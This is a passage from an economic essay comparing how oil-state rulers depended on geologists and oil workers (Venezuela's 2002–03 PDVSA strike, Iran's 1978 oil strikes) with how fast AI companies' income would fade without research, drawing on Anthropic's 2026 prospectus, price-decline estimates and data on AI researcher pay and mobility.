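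At first, finding oil did not require geology. An experienced salt-well driller sank the famous Pennsylvania well of 1859, and for decades many oilmen dismissed geology, saying it had never filled an oil tank. They changed their minds after geologists showed that oil collects under arches in the rock, which surveyors could map from the surface. A rich find in Oklahoma in the early 1910s confirmed the theory, and for about fifteen years afterward such maps led to most new American discoveries.

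David and Wright also describe countries that grew rich on minerals without supporting science, so oil rulers may not have the same reasons to support it that people expect AI rulers to have. Spain controlled much of the world's mineral output from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century but stayed far behind in geology and metallurgy. Australia spent little on advanced mining education in the nineteenth century, although mining was very important there. The Soviet Union showed that a dictatorship could catch up quickly once it wanted to. Its mineral production grew more than twice as fast between 1926 and 1937 as American production had in its best period of the twentieth century. Surveys and mining schools raised output under both political systems, so their success in the United States is poor evidence that mineral science needs political freedom.

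The Gulf's oil reserves grew mostly through foreign knowledge. American and British companies explored the region and developed its fields while most of its people had little schooling, as in Oman under Sultan Said.

### Hiring the skill

Rulers of oil states can still buy much of the knowledge they need. Service companies drill wells, measure what is in the rock and repair equipment for a fee, without owning the oil. American producers depend on them too, and 43 of the 135 companies in the Dallas Fed's survey were in this business. In the 1990s, several governments showed interest in letting foreign companies develop their poorer fields in the same way. Adelman explained this interest by noting that the companies could reuse what they had learned elsewhere, especially in the United States.

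The ruler has a strong bargaining position because the oil field can't be moved. Several companies can offer to do the same work, which holds the fee down, and none of them can sell the oil without the ruler. A company that knew how to train the best AI model would have less reason to work for a fee, because with enough compute it could train the model for itself and keep the profit. So the oil industry's market for expertise may be a poor guide to AI, unless a ruler controls something that researchers can't easily find elsewhere, such as cheap power or a large share of the world's chips.

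Oil-producing countries can also hire individual engineers from abroad. Americans filled most of the skilled jobs at Aramco in its early decades, when it was the Arabian American Oil Company, and foreign geologists, engineers and managers still work throughout the Gulf's oil industry. Their right to live there usually depends on their jobs. They can't vote, few become citizens, and an engineer who campaigned for a free press could expect to be sent home.

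Foreign oil experts can also go home, or move to Houston or Calgary. In the exit, voice and loyalty game, that option could force a ruler who depends on them to make concessions. In practice the concessions have been high salaries and comfortable housing. The oil monarchies have used foreign expertise for most of a century without extending political rights to the experts, let alone to the rest of the population.

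Some rulers have also trained their own people. Saudi Arabia founded a College of Petroleum and Minerals near Aramco's headquarters in 1963, and Saudis now hold most of the company's jobs. So the need for skill gave the kingdom a reason to build a good technical college, but it did not lead to elections.

### Venezuela's dismissed oil workers

Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, lost about half its staff in a few months in 2002 and 2003. The losses resulted from a strike that began on 2 December 2002, when business groups and unions set out to make President Hugo Chávez resign or submit to a recall referendum. About 5,000 PDVSA managers and employees helped launch the strike, according to Inter Press Service. It stopped refineries, tankers and the computers that printed invoices.

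The strike showed that the Venezuelan government's income depended on the strikers. Venezuela had produced about 3 million barrels a day before it, and Hart Energy, a trade publisher, reports that output fell as low as 25,000. PDVSA later put its losses at 12.8 billion dollars, according to *Minister*, a BNamericas report on the company's 2003 accounts.

Chávez responded to the strike by firing as many as 12,000 of PDVSA's 38,000 workers by February 2003 and bringing back retired staff to replace them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. Hart Energy gives a later figure of 18,900 strikers removed from the payroll. Chávez won a recall referendum in 2004 and stayed in office until he died in 2013.

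Accounts differ on how well the industry managed without the dismissed workers. In the first week of February, the government claimed output of 2 million barrels a day, while the IEA estimated 1.2 million (Southeast Missourian, 2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Venezuelan Oil Output Close to Normal After Strike* (2003) reported PDVSA's claim, six weeks after the strike, that it was producing 3 million, nearly as much as before, but the company had good reason to reassure its customers. Three years after the dismissals, the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On* reported that production still had not recovered. Even by the lower estimates, retired staff and the remaining half of the workforce restored a large part of the output within weeks.

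The long-term damage looks much worse. GEO ExPro's *Before the collapse in oil production, Venezuela saw another collapse* reports that output fell from 3 million barrels a day in 1998 to about a third of that twenty years later, and attributes the fall partly to the loss of technical staff. Its evidence is the testimony of two former PDVSA employees, who may well be right but are not neutral. PDVSA attributes some of the loss to the strike, which it says ruined old wells that needed constant injection of water, steam or gas.

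Nobody can say how much of the decline came from the dismissals alone, because much else went wrong in those twenty years. PDVSA's payroll grew from 43,000 to 143,000 people by 2016, and Caracas Chronicles' *The Revolution Annihilated Oil Workers* (2019) quotes a claim that 45,000 of them did not work in oil. The company invested too little in its fields, oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the United States imposed financial sanctions in 2017. When the Dallas Fed asked about Venezuela in March 2026, one service-company executive wrote that output would eventually rise a good deal, but only with heavy investment, which would depend on political stability.

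High prices also protected Chávez from the consequences. At lower prices, he might have had to ask the engineers to return. Oil rose over the next five years to a record 146 dollars a barrel in July 2008. A country that sells 2.5 million barrels a day at 90 dollars earns more than twice as much as one that sells 3.1 million at 30.

The strikers were also more likely to fail because they demanded that Chávez leave office, and no amount of oil revenue would have compensated him for that. Many of them had joined a strike in April 2002 that helped set off a brief coup against him, so he had reason to fear them even as employees. His refusal is therefore weak evidence about what PDVSA's staff could have won by asking only for better pay or less political interference, but it does show that a ruler may accept a large loss of skill to stay in power.

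The engineers' skills kept their value abroad. Lino Carrillo, a former PDVSA manager, spent two years looking for work in Caracas and using up his savings before he joined an oil sands project in Canada. Many other engineers left too. Their departure harmed Venezuela but gave them no influence over Chávez, who had already decided to do without them.

### The strike against the Shah

Iran's oil workers stopped production in the autumn of 1978, and this time the ruler fell. Iran had been producing 6.05 million barrels a day, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Iranian Oil Crisis*. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that a 15-day strike in November cost the treasury more than a billion dollars, and that a further slowdown in December immediately cut output by 2 million barrels a day. The Shah left in January 1979, and an uprising on 10 and 11 February brought down his government.

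In *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018), Peyman Jafari draws on secret police files and interviews with 20 oil workers to argue that the oil strikes were decisive. The Shah had survived mass demonstrations since January 1978, but the loss of oil paralysed and split the state. The strikers were a small part of the population. Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* puts the oil industry's share of Iran's 3.54 million workers at 2.3 percent, or 4.5 percent including subcontractors, which is roughly 80,000 to 160,000 people.

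The oil strikes were one of several causes of the Shah's fall. By the time they began in September, a cinema fire had killed more than 400 people and the army had shot demonstrators in Tehran, and many Iranians blamed the regime for both. Other industries joined a general strike in October and November. The Shah also wavered between concessions and repression, and later complained that messages from American officials had confused him. Chávez, by contrast, still had many supporters and could find people willing to go back to work. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the oil stoppage alone contributed to the Shah's fall.

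The Iranian strikers' power came from their numbers and from how quickly they could cut off oil income, not from rare scientific knowledge. That power lasted for a while after the revolution, when the threat of further strikes weakened the oil company's head office. MERIP (1980) quotes a former energy adviser to the Shah's government as saying that "Real power lies in the oil fields of the south". But by late 1981, as Jafari recounts, Ayatollah Khomeini's followers had taken sole control of the state and suppressed their rivals. The workers had helped to remove the Shah, but they could not stop Khomeini from becoming the next autocrat.

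### Why coal gave workers more power

Both strikes seem to contradict the political theorist Timothy Mitchell, who argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that oil weakened workers. In Mitchell's account, industrial countries once ran on coal, which large numbers of miners dug underground, out of sight of their managers. The coal then travelled along a few railways and canals, where a small number of people could stop it. Miners, railwaymen and dockers used this power in the decades around 1900 to win voting rights, unions and welfare laws. Oil needs fewer workers, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. It flows through pipelines under its own pressure or with the help of pumps, and if a strike stops one supply, tankers can bring oil from elsewhere.

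The last of these points concerns the buyers. When Iran stopped exporting, importing countries paid more but could still buy oil from other producers, while the Shah had no second oil industry to replace the lost income. Oil workers may therefore have little power over importing countries but a great deal over a ruler who depends on oil income. Mitchell's argument explains why British or French workers could win less by interrupting energy supplies after their countries switched from coal to oil. It is less convincing as a reason to think oil rulers can ignore their own workers, and Jafari's history of Iran is strong evidence against that conclusion.

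Still, Mitchell is right that the number of workers matters. Coal employed so many people that concessions to miners reached a large part of the working class. A ruler who relies on oil income can pay a much smaller workforce well, hire foreigners for some of the jobs, and watch the rest closely.

### How much of the premise survives

Over a century, oil income has depended on new ideas. Without better geology and engineering, much of the oil that has funded rulers would still be in the ground. But over the five or ten years that a ruler is likely to plan for, oil income in the Gulf needs little innovation, because known methods can keep large, cheap fields producing and income would fall slowly even without investment. Shale needs much more innovation, as do old fields like Venezuela's that need constant care.

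The oil industry also gives little support to the idea that a ruler who needs experts must treat the public well. The Gulf monarchies needed experts from the beginning and mostly imported them. Venezuela's experts were harder to replace, but Chávez dismissed them anyway. Iran's oil workers had the most influence, because they could stop the income within days while much of the country was already in revolt. AI researchers would find it harder to stop their employers' income so quickly. If they all stopped work tomorrow, the existing models would keep running, and the companies would lose income only as fast as customers found something better.

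## Company accounts and prices: how fast AI income fades without research

Several AI companies keep releasing new models, so customers rarely wait long for a better one. How much a company would lose by stopping its research depends on how quickly its customers would leave and how far it would have to cut prices to keep them. The most useful accounts come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. They are in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before a planned public sale of shares. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results.

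### What the accounts show

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (IANS, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

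This growth has produced very little profit so far. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of 974 million dollars, in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of 567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to 5.0 billion dollars of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to 2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that most of its 23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares became more valuable.

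Compute is the largest cost. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at 9.9 billion dollars in the third quarter, or 58 percent of revenue. This includes running models for customers as well as developing new ones, so it is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on compute for research. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, calculates that compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.51 dollars for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

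Aramco's oil and gas production business made 71 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that margin, Anthropic would have made $12 billion in profit in the third quarter. A ruler who taxed only profits would have collected a great deal from Aramco and very little from Anthropic.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is further from making a profit. In 2025 it spent 34 billion dollars and had revenue of 13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts its loss at about 38.5 billion, which must include other charges, since spending exceeded revenue by only 21 billion. The 34 billion covers the whole business, so research cost less than that. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that the company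 is on track to use up 45 billion dollars of cash in 2026 and another 40 billion in 2027.

A trained model can bring in much more than it costs to run even while the company reports these losses, because the company also has to recover what it spent on development and pay for the next model. Economists call such a surplus a quasi-rent. It looks like rent once the asset exists, but nobody would have built the asset without expecting it. A government could take most of the surplus for a year or two and the existing models would keep running, but investors would then have little reason to pay for new ones. Rulers of oil states have been able to take most of the surplus from their fields for decades because a field stays valuable even if nobody develops another.

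Anthropic warned investors that its revenue would not go on growing at the same rate, adding that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and reads it as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do its research. On this reading, Anthropic does not expect to earn enough from its existing models. A company selling shares has reasons to make its research plans sound essential, but it also has legal reasons not to invent risks.

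### How fast the price of a given performance falls

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI performance, has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate for a single test can be very different from this average. In less than 18 months, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents, which is a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

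At the average rate, a level of performance that sells for 100 dollars today would sell for 100 ÷ 13, or about 7.70 dollars, in a year. The time it takes to halve is

ln 2 ÷ ln 13 = 0.27 years, or about 3.2 months.

For oil, the International Energy Agency expects world output to fall by about 8 percent a year without new investment. Each year would leave 92 percent of the year before, so output would halve in

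ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.92 = 8.3 years.

The price of a given AI performance therefore halves about 31 times as fast as the output of neglected oil fields.

| What falls | Rate | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given AI performance | 13-fold a year | 3.2 months |
| American-style shale output without investment | More than 35 percent in the first year, another 15 percent in the second | Two to three years |
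| World oil output without investment | 8 percent a year | 8.3 years |
| Output of the Middle East and Russia without investment | 45 percent in ten years | 11.6 years |

Even shale oil output falls far more slowly than the price of a given level of AI performance. But the table compares the quantity of oil with the price of AI. A neglected oil field sells fewer barrels each year, at a price its owner mostly cannot control. An AI company that stopped its research could still run its old model as often as before, but customers would pay less for each use. Income would fall at the same rate as the quantity or the price only if nothing else changed.

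Open-weight models help push the price down. Once one performs as well as a company's closed model, any firm with enough chips can run it and charge little more than it costs to run. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* named Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot had published the model's weights a month earlier.

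The length of that lag matters less because closed models also compete with one another. At Epoch AI's average rate, the price of today's best performance would fall by 47 percent in three months and by 72 percent in six. If open-weight models were six months behind, most of the fall would happen before they caught up. They matter more afterwards, because closed rivals might agree to stop cutting prices, or some might go out of business, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

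Some of Anthropic's customers can use these models to pay it less. Sacra reports that the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American firms such as Fireworks run the newer Kimi K3 on machines in the United States for customers who do not want to send their data to China.

### Why income falls more slowly than price

Anthropic's prices have fallen far less than 13-fold a year. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions took about 600 million dollars off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. If its prices had fallen at Epoch AI's rate, by 47 percent in a quarter, the same sales would have brought in about 5.5 billion dollars less.

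Most of the difference probably arises because customers keep moving to better models. Few companies want last year's performance at a thirteenth of the price if this year's model can finish a job that last year's could not. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for Sonnet 5.5, its cheaper model, and $10 for Fable 5.1, which it sells for long, demanding projects. Running costs may explain part of this gap, but customers would not pay five times as much for Fable if they saw no difference in the work.

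The slow fall in Anthropic's prices is good evidence that research protects income, but it can't show how fast income would fall without research, because Anthropic released new models throughout the period.

Greater use can also make up for lower prices. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and customers buy 13 times as much of it, the seller's revenue stays the same. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Cheaper AI makes it worthwhile to use AI for more tasks, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than a conversation does. But a company that stopped its research could not count on selling all this extra work, because rivals could do the same tasks for less.

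It is harder to tell from the accounts how loyal customers are. By the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for 13.8 billion dollars of future services, which is about ten weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Use-based charges brought in 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest. A customer that pays by use can move most of its work to another company without cancelling anything. Sacra observes that many firms use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as each new release changes which model does a task best.

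Customers also switch suppliers for reasons other than quality. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so a few similar decisions could do serious damage.

However, an AI company sells more than access to a model. A law firm may have connected Claude to its files, written instructions for its recurring work and trained its staff to use it. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Redoing this setup and training with another supplier takes time, and a slightly better model may not be worth the trouble. Google can put its models into its search engine, office software and phones, which people would keep using even if the models fell somewhat behind.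 Income from a widely used product should therefore outlast its model's lead, though software companies can also switch to another supplier's model and keep their customers.

The third quarter of 2026 offers a partial test, because Anthropic seems to have fallen behind for a while. Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth to models that were weaker than its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, another of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth dropped from 144 percent in the previous quarter to 47 percent, so the setback may have cost it billions of dollars in new sales, but its revenue still rose.

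Other causes could explain the slowdown. Mowshowitz mentions problems with data retention and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, says demand for the company's products may be close to its limit. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at 80 billion dollars a year by the end of October, up from 65 billion in July, which suggests that any damage did not last. But Anthropic was still developing better models, and customers could expect the next one soon, whereas a company that had given up research would have had no new model to bring them back.

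### How long a single model earns

A newer model can replace a company's top model within months. In the week ending 18 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by volume on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. By November, Sacra listed Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's model for complex coding and professional work. Customers who moved from one to the other stayed with Anthropic, so how quickly a model is replaced is weak evidence of how long the company keeps its customers.

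Old models can also stay useful after newer ones appear. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is still built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although Moonshot has since released at least two stronger models. But anyone can download Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot may not earn much from its continued use.

Whether a model repays its development cost depends on how its surplus, the revenue left after running costs, changes over time. Suppose a model costs 3 billion dollars to develop and at first brings in a surplus of 500 million a month. If the surplus stayed the same, the model would repay its development cost in six months. If the surplus halved every 3.2 months, along with the price of the model's performance, it would total only about 2.3 billion even if the company ran the model forever, which is less than the model cost to develop. To hold the surplus steady, the company would have to sell 13 times as much of the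 model's work each year as the year before, and the cost of running each unit of work would have to fall as fast as its price.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that recent models have done much better than that. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue exceeded all its spending on compute and infrastructure by about $6 billion. That surplus was larger than the $4.4 billion it had spent on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the first nine months of 2025. The comparison leaves out salaries and other costs, and the models on sale in the second quarter also benefited from compute that Anthropic bought in the six months between the two periods. But the company still made an operating profit that quarter after counting those other costs and its work on the next models.

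OpenAI's losses could mean that its models don't earn back what they cost to develop, or only that it is spending much more on the next ones. Suppose a company's current model cost 1 billion dollars to develop and earns 2 billion after running costs. If the company spends 5 billion on the next model in the same year, it reports a loss of 3 billion, even though the current model has earned back twice its development cost. The company can continue this way as long as each model earns more than the one before. But if growth stops and the new model also earns only 2 billion, the company doesn't recover the 5 billion it spent.

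Anthropic has bet heavily on further growth. It has committed to spending about 895 billion dollars, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with about half due before 2031. Williams concludes that its yearly revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the cost. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that about 214 billion dollars of the total is still subject to conditions or termination rights. Payments due in the 12 months after September total 69.8 billion dollars, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at the third quarter's pace.

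### What stopping would save and cost

If Aramco had stopped investing, it would have saved more than it lost for at least two years. The same calculation for Anthropic requires a guess about its research spending. If half of its third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure went to research, stopping that research would have saved about 4.9 billion dollars a quarter, or 29 percent of revenue.

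If revenue fell as fast as the price of a given level of performance, and use did not grow, it would be 29 percent lower after about seven weeks. From then on, Anthropic would lose more each week than it saved. If revenue fell by only 5 percent a quarter, the drop that price cuts and discounts alone would have caused, Anthropic would reach that point after about 19 months.

Many customers would need more than seven weeks to move their work, so that estimate is probably too short. Nineteen months is probably too long, because it assumes that Anthropic could stop improving its models and still charge nearly as much as before. Customers who heard that research had ended might leave early to avoid depending on a product with no future. The savings would also be less than half the compute bill, because Anthropic has already promised to pay for much of its compute and would have to find another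 use for it.

Even on the longer estimate, a ruler who dismissed a country's AI researchers could see the effect on tax revenue before the next budget or the one after. If the ruler cut oil exploration instead, the effect would take closer to 20 years to appear.

### Competition as the cause

All of this describes companies with strong rivals. A model does not wear out with use, so without rivals its price does not have to fall. Suppose a company charges 10 dollars for a task that costs it 1 dollar to run, and the customer's only alternative is to pay a person 12 dollars. The company can keep charging 10 dollars for years if no other AI can do the task. If a rival offers the same work for 3 dollars, the company has to cut its price to about 3 dollars, even though its model has not changed. The need for constant innovation therefore comes from competition, and a ruler who could suppress competition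 might be able to do without most of the research.

A monopolist would still have to maintain its model, because a model trained in 2026 lacks information about later laws, prices and programming languages, and users keep finding ways around its safeguards. But it could deal with much of this by training the model on new data with the old methods. That would be more like repairing oil wells than inventing a better model, and a small technical staff might manage it. The monopolist could also earn more by improving the model, but its incentive would be weaker. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new profits partly replace those it already earns.

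A ruler could create such a monopoly at home by merging the country's AI companies and banning foreign models, but this would protect only domestic sales. If a country earned 40 billion dollars from AI at home and 60 billion from exports, the exports would still be exposed to foreign competition. The ban would also have to stop people from running open-weight models they had already downloaded.

Protecting the market would also leave everyone else in the country paying more for AI than buyers abroad. If foreign prices kept falling 13-fold a year while domestic prices stayed the same, after two years companies abroad would pay 1/169 of the domestic price for the same AI performance. Domestic manufacturers, banks and hospitals would have to compete or make do with the more expensive product. A ruler who lived mainly on oil exports might accept this, but one who also depended on taxes from the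 rest of the economy would lose some of that revenue and have a reason to let the foreign models in.

An agreement to pause research could protect income without a monopoly, but only if it covered nearly every capable developer. If the leading companies stopped and open-weight developers did not, the pause would protect the leaders' income roughly until the others caught up. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone, because most of any slowdown would have to apply to the whole industry. Oil exporters have a similar problem when they agree to limit production, because each can earn more by secretly exceeding its quota.

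The number of rivals might also fall without any agreement. Few companies can sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars or lose $45 billion in cash in a year. If investors stopped financing such losses, one or two survivors might be able to raise prices and slow their research. But in late 2026 Anthropic still faced OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers. The US government could regulate or merge the American companies, but it could not order Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek to stop publishing models.

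Given this objection, the accounts are strong evidence that a company with capable rivals must keep improving its models to keep its income, but little evidence of how a protected monopoly would fare. People who expect AI income to keep rulers dependent on research have to assume that competition will last and that rulers cannot shut it out without giving up more than they are willing to lose. Both assumptions look reasonable for a country that exports AI, but less so for a ruler content with a captive home market.

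Competition between models does less harm to the owners of compute than to the model developers. Anthropic spent more than half of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and has a contract to supply it with about $121 billion of cloud services. If Anthropic lost customers to a rival, the rival would need compute too, and might rent it from the same suppliers. Income from compute isn't secure either, since The Information has reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. But a government that owned data centres and power stations could earn money from AI without knowing how to build the best model. It would have to replace its chips as better ones came out, but could buy them abroad, much as Gulf rulers bought the skill to run their oil fields.

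## The AI research workforce: size, pay and record of bargaining

An AI company that has to keep improving its models needs people as well as chips, and not many people do this work. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, including sales staff, lawyers and accountants, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for The Information. Nobody publishes a count of frontier researchers, partly because companies define "researcher" differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the word for everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects.

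Author lists vary just as widely. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 people, while the Chinese company DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model lists about 200. If between a third and a half of OpenAI's staff do research in the broad sense, and half a dozen companies are about the same size, then 9,000 to 13,500 people do frontier research. This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The Iranian oil workforce that went on strike against the Shah was roughly ten times as large as this research workforce. The people who decide which AI ideas deserve a large experiment must be far fewer.

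Only a small part of this workforce works on AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the safety staff at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Pay and movement between firms

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, about half as much even after adjusting for China's lower prices.

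In the summer of 2025, a few people were offered hundreds of times more. Meta was hiring for a new "superintelligence" laboratory after its Llama 4 models had disappointed users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted a package worth about 250 million dollars over four years. According to The Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down an offer that could have reached 1.5 billion dollars, though Meta disputed that account. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later. Such packages consist largely of shares received over several years, so a recruit who leaves early gives up much of the total.

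Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. By then many researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. In 2024 Google had agreed to pay about $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought one of the company's founders, Noam Shazeer, back to Google. Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind modern language models, left again for OpenAI in June 2026. In the same month John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on proteins at Google DeepMind, went to Anthropic.

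It is harder to say how often ordinary researchers move. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 reported moves between five laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* covers six laboratories over the same period but lists only 27, of which 12 were from OpenAI to Meta. Both lists depend on press coverage, so they are better evidence of where famous people went than of turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. Losing 20 to 36 percent of recruits within two years is painful, but each company kept most of them.

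Researchers told Axios that they also care about access to compute, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some worry that they won't command such pay for long, because AI systems will take over more of the work. In the bargaining models, people in that position have reason to demand lasting guarantees while they are still needed. But the researchers Axios describes mostly want money now, which protects them individually whatever happens to their profession.

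### Researchers from abroad

Most leading AI researchers in the United States took their first degrees abroad. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* looked at researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and the rest elsewhere. The sample includes universities, so the shares at AI companies may differ. In July 2025 an investor posted online a list of 44 members of Meta's new laboratory. It described three quarters of them as first-generation immigrants and half as coming from China, but nobody has confirmed it.

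The United States, the leading AI country, has relied heavily on other countries' schools to educate its AI researchers, and a ruler made rich by AI might do the same. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Immigrants also need permission to stay, which gives the government some power over them. In September 2025 the US government imposed a fee of 100,000 dollars on many new applications for the H-1B visa, the usual work permit for foreign engineers. A company that pays a junior researcher 350,000 dollars a year can afford the fee, so it is a poor test of whether the government needs such people, but the government evidently did not think it had to make hiring them easy.

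### Whether talent or compute is scarcer

Meta's offers show that at least one company thought it lacked talent. The opposite view, that progress comes mainly from computing power, has a long history. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and observed that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those that imitated human understanding of the game, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

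Sutton's lesson was about what researchers should work on. It does not imply that companies can do without researchers, since someone still had to invent the general methods. In an account of the essay, the economics website Econlib similarly says that human insight has moved from putting knowledge into the machine to steering how it learns. Sutton wrote before companies spent billions of dollars on training, so later studies can test the claim with much better data.

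*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It uses each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry improved by the equivalent of a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

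Among smaller models, skill mattered much more. Some developers matched others' performance with up to 61 times less compute. Even within one company, the most compute-efficient models were about 40 times as efficient as the least. Good researchers can therefore make a large difference, but they mostly help a company make a cheap model and do little to help it take the lead.

The study probably understates the importance of talent because it calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and takes the decision to use that compute as given. A company needs people who can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run, but the regression counts their work as an effect of scale. Meta had plenty of chips when it released Llama 4 and still felt it had to spend heavily on staff.

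An earlier estimate was that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues asked which ideas had produced that gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and found that most saved less than half of the compute. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, a model design that Shazeer and seven colleagues at Google published in 2017, and from a better rule, published by DeepMind in 2022, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. These two changes accounted for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

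The transformer's advantage also grew with the amount of compute. In their experiments it was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, and they estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient for the largest models of 2017. They trained only very small models, so the larger figures are extrapolations. If those figures are roughly right, a few people's ideas were extremely valuable, but only to companies with enough chips to exploit them. Both ideas also soon became public, so Google and its competitors could use the transformer whether or not its eight authors stayed at Google.

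Companies also use most of their research compute to look for ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, a tenth of it on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final training runs took 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

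This spending helps to explain the pay. A researcher whose judgement made 5 billion dollars of research compute 2 percent more productive would be worth 100 million dollars a year. With a compute budget of 50 million, the same judgement would be worth 1 million. Skilled people and compute therefore make each other more valuable. Neither is decisive in general, and which one is scarcer at a given moment depends on what a company already has.

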